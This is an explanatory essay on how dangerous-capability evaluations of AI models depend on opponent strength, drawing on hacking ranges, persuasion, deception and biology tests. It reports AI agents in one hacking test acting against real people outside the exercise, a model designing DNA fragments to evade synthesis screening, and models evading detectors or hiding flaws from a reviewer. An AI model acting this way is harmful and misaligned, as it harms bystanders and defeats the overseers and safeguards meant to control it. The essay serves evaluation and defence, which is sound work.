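# Measuring AI capabilities whose danger depends on the strength of the opponent

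## Why one model gets different scores against different opponents

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks, manipulating people, deceiving its overseers or helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers and governments use these tests to decide how to release a model and what protections it needs. The result depends on both the system and what it is up against: how secure the network is, how suspicious the reader is, how attentive the overseer is, or how hard the laboratory procedure is for a beginner.

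Suppose an AI system writes a phishing email that poses as a reminder about an unpaid supplier invoice to trick readers into clicking a harmful link. A tester sends it to 200 accountants, who handle such reminders all day, and 60 of them (30%) click. The tester then sends the same email to 200 engineers at the same firm, who never see invoices, and 6 (3%) click. The email has no success rate independent of who receives it. Pooling the two groups gives 16.5%, but that figure depends heavily on the mix of recipients. With 300 accountants and 100 engineers, it would have been about 23%. The ranking of two AI systems can also change with the recipients. If a second system writes a fake code-review notice that tricks 5% of the accountants and 20% of the engineers, it ranks below the first system when tested on accountants but above it when tested on engineers.

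Companies run into this problem when they send fake phishing emails to their own staff as training and then worry about high click rates. Steves, Greene and Theofanos (2019), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), wrote in *A Phish Scale* that click rates should vary because some emails are harder to detect than others. They noted that detection becomes much harder when the premise of the email fits the reader's work. In slides on the resulting scale, NIST rates difficulty separately for different job families, from "least" where the email has little to do with the job to "very" where it matches closely.

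Mathematics exams vary in difficulty too, so a score of 80% has to be reported with the name of the exam, but that name is enough to identify the test. Everyone who sits the exam gets the same problems, solving one problem doesn't make the next one harder, and a theorem that a system can prove in the exam is the same theorem outside it. Describing an opponent as "an accounts office" specifies far less. Accountants at another firm may be warier because of a fraud last month, and those in the tested office will become warier once one of them has had to reset a password.

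### Opponents, success rates and uplift

The *opponent* in a test is whatever stands between the AI system and its goal. It can be a person or something that doesn't resist on purpose, such as a delicate laboratory technique. *Opponent strength* is how much the opponent lowers a given attacker's chance of success or increases the resources the attacker needs to succeed. It depends on the attacker, so the engineers above are strong opponents against one who sends a fake invoice and weaker opponents against one who sends a fake code review.

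The *success rate* is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. It depends on the model, the opponent, and *elicitation*, the effort testers make to get the best performance out of the model. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists some of the usual methods. Testers can prompt the model to break a task into parts, give it a command line or internet access, generate many answers and keep the best, or run several copies that criticise one another. The institute cites research in which such methods improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have.

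*Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than a comparable group does without it. It also depends on the opponent. Suppose volunteers without AI write phishing emails that catch 20% of the accountants and 2% of the engineers, while volunteers with AI catch 30% and 3%. The uplift is ten percentage points against the accountants and one point against the engineers, although AI multiplied the success rate by 1.5 in both cases. Uplift disappears if the readers click on everything, because both groups score 100%, or if the firm's email system strips out every link, because both score zero. A finding of no uplift can therefore come from a useless model or from an opponent too weak or too strong to reveal a difference.

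In biology, the opponent is the task, and writing a protocol is plainly a different task from carrying out laboratory work. Two results suggest that the benefit of AI can differ greatly between them. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a study in which non-experts with a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI had no significant effect on how many completed a multi-step procedure by hand. These were separate studies, so the contrast is only suggestive.

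### Obstacles, guards and adversaries

Opponents also differ in how they respond to an attempt. A *passive obstacle*, such as a locked computer or a technique that takes months of practice, does not respond at all. A failed attempt uses up the attacker's time and perhaps materials, but leaves the obstacle as it was. One model's results can still vary widely across passive obstacles. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the security firm Irregular worked with OpenAI to test the model GPT-6 Astra on challenges involving current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, grouped by predicted difficulty. The model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the elite ones. Its overall score, 86 of 226 or 38%, depends on how many challenges of each grade the suite contains, like the pooled figure for the two offices. The model also did better on the hard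 challenges than on the medium ones, which suggests that predicted difficulty is only a rough guide to opponent strength.

An *automatic guard* inspects each attempt and blocks it or lets it through by a fixed rule. Spam filters work this way. So does the screening that companies use when they make DNA to order and want to catch dangerous sequences. A test by the biosecurity group SecureBio covers the second case: the model has to design DNA fragments that would get past screening and still assemble into a virus. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave this test to Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026, and the model met all five grading criteria for one pathogen out of ten. It had full marks on the criteria for evading the screen and for aspects of whether a company could synthesise the fragments, and lost points on whether the fragments would assemble into something that works. The score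 of one in ten thus mixes two opponents, and the guard was not the one that held the model back. (Anthropic doubts the automatic grading, which can pass designs that would fail biologically and reject some that might work, and it intends to drop the test from future reports.)

A *thinking adversary* watches what the attacker does and adapts. For example, a security team might disconnect a machine after an alert, someone suspicious of a message might call their bank, and an overseer might ask a follow-up question. The adversary can also be another AI model.

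The opponent affects the score more when the attacker can try repeatedly. Suppose a single attempt works 5% of the time. Against a passive obstacle, ten independent attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Against an automatic guard, the chance may be even higher because the attacker can learn about gaps in the guard's rule from each blocked attempt. Against a security team that closes the way in after the first failure, the chance stays at 5%. A success rate "within ten attempts" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether anyone was watching.

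Hacking involves all three kinds of opponent: the software, programs that flag suspicious activity, and the staff who respond. Tests have tended to leave out the staff. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) described how hard it is to find standard hacking puzzles with good defensive monitoring, even though a model's ability to avoid detection is "probably the first thing" Ghanem would want to check.

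In persuasion, the opponent is a person who can think, but a test may give them little chance to. A participant who reads one message and fills in a questionnaire cannot argue back or ask a friend, so they are close to a passive obstacle. The automatic guards in persuasion are the filters on social media platforms. Deception tests set the AI system against a judge, which may be a program with a fixed cut-off or a person who can ask questions. In biology, most of the resistance is passive and comes from the materials, equipment and manual skill required, while the main automatic guard is order screening. Suppliers' staff and investigators could act as thinking adversaries, but they are very hard to include in a laboratory study.

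### Weak elicitation and weak opponents

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* splits a capability evaluation into four steps. The developer chooses a measure of the harm, builds a stand-in task that resembles it, gets the best performance it can from the model on that task, and extrapolates to the real setting. Weak elicitation is a failure at the third step, and it understates the attacker's ability. A weak opponent is part of the stand-in task, and it leads the developer to overstate what the attacker would achieve in the real setting. The developer cannot tell from the score alone which mistake has made it misleading.

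A test score can err in both directions at once. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a test on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising or testing attacks safely. The range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The institute capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write), and performance was still improving at the cap, so an attacker with more money would probably succeed more often. But the network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for actions that would set off alerts, so it would probably succeed less often against a network with a security team. The size of each effect is unknown. The institute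 concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, and has since moved on to harder ranges.

An invented example shows how the errors combine. Suppose real attackers, using a model as well as they know how, would succeed 40% of the time against the networks they target. Suppose too that poor elicitation halves a score, a test network weaker than the real ones doubles it, and a stronger one halves it.

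| | Test network weaker than real ones | As strong as real ones | Stronger than real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation as good as real attackers' | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| Elicitation worse than real attackers' | 40% | 20% | 10% |

With poor elicitation and a weak network, the errors cancel and the tester gets the right number by luck. If the tester then increases the computing budget but keeps the same network, the score jumps to 80%, which looks like a leap in capability although the model has not changed. With poor elicitation and a strong network, both errors lower the score, and the tester reports a quarter of the true rate. A strong test network therefore makes a dangerous model more likely to be judged safe, even though it can seem like the cautious choice.

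Testers can separate the effects of weak elicitation and a weak opponent by changing one thing at a time. If a larger budget raises the score against an unchanged network, the earlier elicitation was too weak. If the score drops when a security team joins an otherwise identical test, the earlier score applied only to networks without one.

How much elicitation is enough depends on which attacker the tester has in mind. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important threats or under-elicit models. As one remedy, it considers giving testers means that attackers lack, such as extra training of the model on the dangerous task. Testers keep that advantage only until someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Tests can also overstate what a novice would get from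 a model if an expert writes the prompts. When Anthropic had people probe Mythos 5.1 for help with biological and chemical weapons, users who knew how to challenge its advice tended to catch its errors, while those who did not carried the errors forward.

### Who runs the tests, and why the safeguards come off

Developers test their own models before release. Anthropic uses automated tests, uplift trials, assessments by outside organisations and red teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help out of the model. Government institutes also test models. Britain's AI Security Institute has evaluated frontier models, the most capable of their time, since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models,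 according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Outside firms such as Irregular also test models in cooperation with developers. The results feed into company safety frameworks. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) explains that they help show whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers further decisions.

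The easiest hacking test to set up is a capture-the-flag puzzle, in which the model has to find a string of text hidden on a vulnerable server and a program checks the answer. Cyber ranges take longer to build but are closer to real networks. Realism can also make a test dangerous. In August 2026 the British AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people outside the exercise. It had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it then paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring, and resumed most testing around the start of October. Tighter access makes the tests safer but may also make the simulated attacker a little weaker than a real one.

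Testers often remove a model's safeguards (its training to refuse dangerous requests and the filters on its inputs and outputs) because a refusal can look like an inability. Anthropic calls this "refusal-based underperformance", and it ran several of its biology tests of Mythos 5.1 on an earlier "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards against harm. According to NIST, developers frequently supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. But Anthropic's helpful-only version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks, and some of its errors of scientific judgement may have been worse than the normal model's.

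Safeguards can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products built on one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. A test without safeguards measures the capabilities of the underlying model, and also covers the case where an attacker gets around the safeguards.

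For a criminal using the public version, the safeguards are part of the opponent because they restrict access to the model's abilities, so a score measured without them means something different. In the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models with their hacking safeguards disabled broke through the institute's hardest range in every completed run, and the institute warned that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 attempts out of 12, the fastest in 5 hours 18 minutes for about $50 of computing, with no security team watching and a head start that came from a setup error. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt on the same range. The comparison between models is more reliable than the 12-out-of-12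 score, provided all the models had the same head start, because they faced the same network.

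## Choosing and describing the opponent before the test

Another institute can extend the comparison between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol next year only if someone has written a description of the network both models were tested on, including details that seemed too obvious to record. Testers should write this description before the first run, because after a score of zero they will be tempted to call the network unusually tough, and after a score of 100% they may remember it as an easy target.

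### Seven things to write down

The table below sets out seven decisions for four tests. The hacking column describes Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute's hardest range, as reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The other three tests are invented. In the persuasion test, a chatbot tries to persuade adults to support a new road charge. In the deception test, a model hides flaws in some of the programs it writes, and a judge has to tell the flawed programs from the honestly written ones. In the biology test, beginners try to grow and modify a harmless bacterium, some with an AI system and some (the control arm) without.

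| | Hacking: Zero Energy | Persuasion: road charge | Deception: hidden flaws | Biology: harmless bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the defender secures in advance | Encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate computer for administrators, patches from before September 2026 | Participants read a leaflet against the charge | Every program must pass automatic checks | Nothing; the difficulty lies in sterile technique and timing |
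| Who watches and can respond | Software that guards each computer; no person or AI responds to alerts | The participant, who can argue back or leave | One reviewer, who can reject a program | A safety supervisor, who gives no advice |
| What each side knows | The model knows its objective and nothing else | Participants know they are talking to an AI; the chatbot knows their age and job | The reviewer knows that some programs have flaws, but not how many | Beginners know the goal but have no protocol |
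| Who moves first, who may adapt | The builders finish the network, then only the model adapts | The chatbot opens, then both adapt | The model writes, then the reviewer may ask one question | The laboratory stays the same; beginners may repeat failed steps |
| Time and money | A median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra | Ten minutes; a flat fee for participants | $2 of computing per program; ten minutes of review | Four weeks and a fixed stock of materials |
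| Starting position | A computer with network access but no company login, plus an accidental advantage | A participant who has agreed to listen | Permission to edit the code | An equipped bench, no experience |
| Cost of being noticed | The software may block a tool, but nobody shuts the attacker out | None | The reviewer discards the program | None |

A *hardened* target is one that its owners have secured in advance through patching, access controls and careful configuration, whether or not anyone is monitoring it. Describing a server as "fully patched" means little without the month of the last patch, because a model's success can depend on how recent the vulnerabilities are. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months.

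What the attacker knows about the defence can matter as much as the defence itself. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which Gemini 2.0 Flash had to search a large file system without setting off a detector that monitors running processes. It succeeded in 50% of attempts when it could see how the detector worked and in 5% when it could not. When it had to encrypt the files instead, the rates were 44% and 10%. But against Wazuh, a security product that monitors individual computers, it completed the search in 10% of attempts with or without that knowledge. The whole benchmark averaged about 25 attempts per task, so 10% is probably two or three successes, and the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

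The side that moves second has an advantage. A reviewer who has studied 50 of the flaws the model has hidden is a stronger judge than one who has seen none, but if the model can then read the reviewer's notes, it regains some of the advantage. If the description of the opponent omits the number of these rounds, readers can't tell whether the reviewer or the model moved last.

A score is conditional on the attacker's starting position. Ghanem's team at the AI Security Institute builds ranges in which the attacker already has a *foothold*, meaning access inside the network. Ghanem explained that attackers have many ways of getting this access and that the team wanted to see what a model does with it. That is a sensible use of testing time. But if one attacker in five gets a foothold and the model succeeds in half of the attempts that start from one, the test score is 50% while the overall success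 rate is 10%.

Testers can vary some conditions from run to run, as long as they record how. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) tested AI defenders under conditions drawn at random before each run: whether simulated employees were using the network, which machines the attacker targeted first, and which of three machines were missing. This makes the results less likely to depend on one unusual setup.

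### The weakest plausible opponent

A weak opponent makes a test inexpensive and easy to repeat. The tester needs no security team, can reset the network to the same state after every run, and can have a program do the scoring. This matters to the AI Security Institute, which often has only a short time with a model before its release, according to Ghanem. Many real targets are weak, too. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, and that none of the weaknesses exploited were new. Testing against a weak opponent also seems cautious, because a model that can't get into an unguarded network presumably can't get into a guarded one.

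One drawback is that scores soon reach the ceiling. In Irregular's simulated attacks on networks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% and its successor GPT-6 Astra 100%, so a third model could not show any improvement. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the newest models were also beginning to exceed the limits of the AI Security Institute's hacking tests. Readers also over-generalise, because they can easily remember that a model took over a company network but forget that no one was watching the network.

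Of these arguments, the one from caution carries the most weight, because a developer could use it to skip the harder tests altogether. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. Every real target is at least as strong against this attacker as the test opponent.
2. The testers get at least as much out of the model as real attackers will.
3. Therefore the success rate in the test is an upper bound on the success rate against real targets.

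A test network can be weak in one respect and unrealistically strong in another. The Zero Energy network has no security team, but it also has no real users, no cloud services and none of the forgotten old machines that accumulate in a real company. An attacker who would normally trick an employee into giving away a password cannot do that there. Testers therefore need to ask which attack routes they have closed by leaving things out.

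The second premise fails when elicitation is poor. Rodriguez and colleagues allowed their model 30 commands per attempt, a limit few real attackers would accept. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that attackers can improve an AI agent's ability by more than 40% without exceeding a fixed computing budget. Suppose a model succeeds in 20% of attempts against a weak test network, but real attackers with better tools would succeed in 60%. If real networks halve that rate, the attackers would still succeed in 30% of attempts, which is more than the supposed upper bound of 20%.

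The second premise can also fail because success in the test doesn't depend on staying hidden. A model with no reason to be careful may guess passwords as fast as it can, lock itself out of accounts it needs, and succeed in 30% of runs. Someone who feared arrest would have told it to work slowly. If the slow method succeeds 50% of the time on the unwatched network and 40% on a watched one, the test has again produced an upper bound that is too low. Testers can fix this by running both methods against the weak network and reporting the higher rate, so the problem is a form of poor elicitation. It is easy to miss because a tester who increases the computing budget may just get more fast guessing.

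Even a valid bound applies only to success rates, not to uplift, which a weak opponent can hide. A bound of 100% is also uninformative, and tests on weak networks increasingly give that result for the best hacking models. The argument is still useful where models fail against weak opponents despite generous elicitation.

### Typical opponents

Testing against a typical opponent can underestimate the harm a model would do, even if that opponent is chosen to represent the targets attackers actually meet. Suppose 90 firms out of 100 can resist a model completely and 10 cannot. The typical firm is safe, so the test score is zero, but an attacker who tries all 100 gets into 10. When attackers can easily make many attempts, the weakest targets matter more than the typical one. Similarly, a fraudster using a model to persuade people would look for those who respond and would have little interest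 in the average adult.

Typical opponents are also hard to build. Zero Energy runs entirely on the fictional company's own machines. The AI Security Institute concedes that this is unusual today, because most organisations rely on cloud services to manage logins and security. For a forecast, drawing several targets at random from a realistic range is better than building one average target.

### The strongest opponent

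Some of the worst harms require an attacker to beat a well-defended target, such as a power grid operator or a major bank. Such organisations patch their systems and employ people to watch them, so a model's success against an unguarded network is weak evidence that it could cause those harms. Under OpenAI's rules, which reflect this reasoning, one way for a model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. A developer with that rule has to test against hardened targets at some point. But an attack on thousands of poorly defended clinics could also be a disaster, so the argument doesn't cover all of the worst harms.

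Strong opponents take a lot of time to build or test against. Antipov (2026) reports in *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов* that Zero Energy took five months to build. Testing a real organisation can take longer. In 2023, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, imitated a foreign state's hackers against a large federal organisation. The exercise lasted about eight months, including three spent working with the defenders afterwards. Ghanem suspects that good ranges are rare partly because the people who could build them are busy defending real systems, and thinks that is "probably a good thing".

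They are also hard to reproduce, because a security team learns from the first attack and is a different opponent by the second. Software can have the same problem. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) describes how leading commercial security products now contain AI components that make their own decisions, often in place of rules that the customer sets. Testers can't look inside such a product, and if its vendor updates it between two tests, a change in the score may be due entirely to the update rather than to the attacking model.

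When a strong opponent stops a model early in a test, the model can seem less dangerous than it is, because its ability at later stages stays hidden. Claude Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, a range in which the target is industrial equipment. The AI Security Institute warned against concluding that the model is bad at attacking such equipment, because it got stuck earlier, in the ordinary office part of the network.

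Zero Energy's builders did not plant a way in, so when GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, testers could not tell from the result alone whether the model was weak or the network had no usable hole. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra settled the question by finding one. Sol's repeated failures had not indicated how close the next model would be to succeeding. Planting a way in ensures that testers know success is possible, but it also makes the network weaker and the test less realistic.

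### An opponent that also uses AI

Models remain in use for months or years, and defenders will get better AI in that time. One view is therefore that a test against today's defenders exaggerates the danger, and that the fair opponent is a future defender with its own AI. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who put AI defenders into cyber ranges, give a practical reason for using them. They argue that such a test stays difficult because the attacker and the defender both improve with each new generation of models.

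The premise that defenders will adopt AI as quickly as attackers do is weak, and NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* disputes it. According to Heaton's (2026) summary of the case in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, an attacker's questions are technical, such as whether a given flaw works, and AI is good at questions with a clear right answer. The defender's obstacles are often organisational. Someone has to find the money to replace an old server, agree a time for patching, and take the blame if a firewall change stops the business. AI does little to remove those obstacles. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that the NCSC's Dave Chismon expects AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated defences struggle to keep pace. Martin also notes that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, so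 defenders are clearly getting faster at some things.

An opponent that changes between tests also changes what the score means. If attacker and defender improve together, the success rate may stay at 40% for years while the attacker becomes far more dangerous to everyone without an AI defender. Such a test measures the gap between two AI systems, and is worth running alongside a test against a fixed network, which shows how the attacker alone has changed.

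### Counting what an attack costs

A success rate doesn't measure the resources an attacker needed. Rodriguez and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, propose judging a model's hacking ability by how much it reduces the resources needed for each stage of an attack. The main risk they see is that AI makes it easy to do work that used to take experts months, such as finding an unknown flaw in a program, and so lets less skilled people attempt it.

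Their method has four steps. Testers first assemble a set of representative attacks, as statisticians choose a basket of goods to measure inflation. The Google DeepMind team drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Testers then divide each attack into seven stages, from scouting the target to the final theft or damage, and look for bottlenecks. These are the points where human attackers need the most time, effort or expertise, or find it hardest to attack many targets at once. Next, testers build tests of those bottlenecks, with realistic defences, and measure how much AI reduces the time, effort and expertise required. Finally, they combine these reductions into one score, and may give more weight to common or especially harmful attacks.

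The choice of defender can change which AI system helps an attacker more. In an invented example, a skilled attacker needs 100 hours to find a flaw and 20 hours to move through an unwatched network. If a security team is watching, the attacker has to move quietly, which takes 200 hours. One AI system finds flaws in a tenth of the time, and another halves the time spent moving through the network. On the unwatched network, the attack takes 30 hours with the first system and 110 with the second, but against the security team it takes 210 hours with the first and 200 with the second.

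| | Unwatched network | Watched network |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 120 hours | 300 hours |
| AI that finds flaws | 30 hours (75% less) | 210 hours (30% less) |
| AI that moves through networks | 110 hours (8% less) | 200 hours (33% less) |

The flaw-finder looks far more dangerous on the unwatched network, but the other system looks slightly more dangerous on the watched one. A tester who follows this framework should therefore choose a defender who makes the attack harder at the same stages as real defenders do. If the test leaves out the security team, the attacker has no need to hide, and a model's skill at hiding appears to make no difference. Rodriguez and colleagues think that other tests neglect this skill. The model they tested solved 40% of the challenges about avoiding detection and related precautions, but only 6.25% of those about exploiting flaws. That model is long out of date,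 and the balance has since changed. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws but 52% on evasion, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

Cost and time can also distinguish models whose success rates have reached the ceiling. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra have the same success rate against Zero Energy, but a typical success with GPT-6 Astra cost $429, about two and a half times the $168 it cost with GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours rather than 15.4.

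The framework is more convincing as a way to design tests than as a way to produce a single number. Its published results are mainly success rates and a map of the stages where costs might fall, so the promised cost score is still largely a proposal. A weighted average could also mislead, because large savings at six stages are worth little to an attacker who cannot get through a necessary seventh.

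### Testing at several strengths

No single opponent meets all of these needs, so testers should use several and keep everything else the same. For hacking, they can build one strong network and weaken it step by step: remove the security team, then the software that guards each computer, then the recent patches. If the score jumps after a step, the testers know which defence was holding the model back. Four separately built networks would cost more and differ in too many ways at once. Each version needs its own entry in the table of seven decisions. Testers also have to elicit the model's abilities equally well at every strength, which may mean telling it to avoid detection on the watched network and letting it ignore that risk on the unwatched one.

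The computing is affordable. Ten runs at each of four opponent strengths would cost about $6,700 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy. They would take about 26 days if run one after another, which is a long delay before a release, but testers with enough copies of the network can run them at the same time. The staff needed to build the network and defend it in the watched runs cost more than the computing.

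In tests with human participants, testing more opponent strengths leaves fewer participants for each. A persuasion study with 400 participants gets 100 for each of four audiences, and its margin of error for each audience is about twice what it would be with all 400 in one. A laboratory study with a few dozen beginners may be too small to split. Its organisers should then pick the strength that matters most for their decision and add a small pilot at an easier level, so that if everyone fails the main task they can tell whether the beginners were close.

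## Hacking tests: how well the target is secured

The AI Security Institute began tracking the hacking ability of AI models in 2023 by asking them questions in a chat window. To keep pace with the models, it moved on to capture-the-flag puzzles and then to simulated company networks. In both the puzzles and the networks, the opponent is mostly a set of decisions someone made before the attack began, such as which software to install, how soon to patch it and which computers can connect to which.

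### Puzzles and ranges

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, someone has deliberately put a flaw in the target. The model knows the flaw is there, which saves it some of the work of a real attack. The institute sorts its puzzles into levels from "technical non-expert" to "expert". No model could complete the expert puzzles before April 2025. About a year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at them.

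The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a finer scale that grades each puzzle by how long a human expert would need to solve it. A model's time horizon is the length of puzzle it solves 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later scored well above that trend. The scale measures opponent strength in human working time, at least for opponents that never react. The measure is rough, because models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and have little trouble with others that people find hard. The institute had also timed people on only a little over a third of the puzzles and used experts' estimates for the rest.

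The puzzles are becoming too easy to measure the strongest models. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Without the cap, success rates are so high that the AI Security Institute can't calculate a time horizon. Such a cap weakens the attacker when testers have no stronger opponent to offer. This is reasonable for comparing models over time, but capped results are little evidence of what an attacker with money could do. The institute and Irregular concluded in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that testers need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on the Zero Energy range, but its median run used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the cap. With a budget of 2.5 million, it would probably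 have failed every time.

Even an expert-level puzzle tests one skill at a time, whereas an attack on a company takes dozens of steps across several computers. If a model succeeds at each step 95% of the time and an attack needs 32 successful steps, it completes 19% of attacks (0.95³² ≈ 0.19). If it gets a second, independent try at every step it fails, its chance per step rises to 99.75% and it completes 92% of attacks. A model with the same puzzle score could therefore fail most attacks or complete nearly all of them, depending on whether the network lets it retry failed steps.

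Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models often do well on individual tasks, such as writing code, but fail to put them in sequence or recover from their own errors. Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate the risk. These failures seem to suggest the opposite, since a model that can't combine its skills is less dangerous than its scores on separate tasks suggest. Irregular's conclusion fits better for a model that recovers well from mistakes, because puzzle scores reflect little of that ability.

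A cyber range tests the whole attack sequence by giving the model a final goal somewhere in a network and leaving it to plan its own way there. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) includes both stand-alone puzzles and ranges in which a model has to work its way across connected systems. The best models of the time succeeded on half of the ranges. Ghanem describes a shift at the AI Security Institute from adapting public puzzles to building ranges with several operating systems and realistic network layouts, chosen to fit the risks the institute worries about.

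Ranges are slow to build, so testers have few of them. When the institute published its time horizons, it had only two ranges, which was not enough to estimate a horizon. One oddly easy puzzle matters little in a set of 100, but an oddly easy range may be half the evidence. Testers also need to reset ranges fully between runs. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes how one AI model used progress another model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money. If that happens by accident in a range, the second model faces a weaker opponent than the first, and testers may attribute the difference in results to the models.

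### The Last Ones and Zero Energy

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small company, from scouting the network to taking it over completely. Its builders planted a weak route for the model to find. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, though it averaged 22 across its attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Because the simulation had no defenders or defensive tools, the AI Security Institute wrote in April 2026 that it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

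The institute later tested a newer version of the same model. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, the industrial range that the earlier version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement by itself, since two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The first completions of Cooling Tower are stronger evidence. Both versions were called Mythos Preview, so testers need to record exactly which version they tested.

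According to Help Net Security, Cooling Tower has seven steps. The original Mythos Preview could not finish it, though it could finish The Last Ones, which has 32. The number of steps depends on how finely the builders divide the attack, and a single hard step can stop a model that would complete 30 easy ones. An average of "22 out of 32" is therefore useful for comparing models on The Last Ones, but nearly useless for comparing that range with anything else.

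Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. The simulated network has separate parts for general business, administration and research, and the model has to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research part. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) dates the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra to 10–13 November. Twelve runs with a median of 15.4 hours would take more than four days if run one after another, so the institute must have run several copies of the network at once.

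The table compares the two ranges, with the Zero Energy details mainly from the account of the institute's technical report by Zorz.

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| First complete solution reported | April 2026 | 1 December 2026 |
| Route to the goal | Planted, 32 steps | None planted |
| Security | Weak; no defensive tools | Hardened; automatic protection on each computer |
| Active defenders | None | None |
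| Starting position | Access to the network | Access to the network without a company login, plus extra reach through a router error |
| Success rates | Mythos Preview 3 of 10, newer version 6 of 10; GPT-5.5 3 of 10 | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-5.6 Sol none |
| Time and cost | About 20 hours for a human, by the institute's estimate | Median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra |

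An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Leaving that run out is fair if the fault really had nothing to do with what the model was doing. Counting it as a failure would give a success rate of 92%.

The table can't show whether hardening a network lowers success rates, because no model appears in both columns. The higher success rates on the right come from later models, and the institute can't say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is, as Thesis9 points out. If GPT-5.6 Sol were run on The Last Ones and succeeded in most attempts, its failures on Zero Energy would show that the hardened network is a much stronger opponent for at least one model. It is also unknown whether Mythos Preview could beat a well-defended network, because the institute has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI models.

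Zero Energy had no planted route to find, so the two Astra models formed hypotheses about how the hardened services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this behaviour in any earlier range. That may be partly because earlier ranges didn't require it, since a model that finds an easy way in has no reason to study how the services work.

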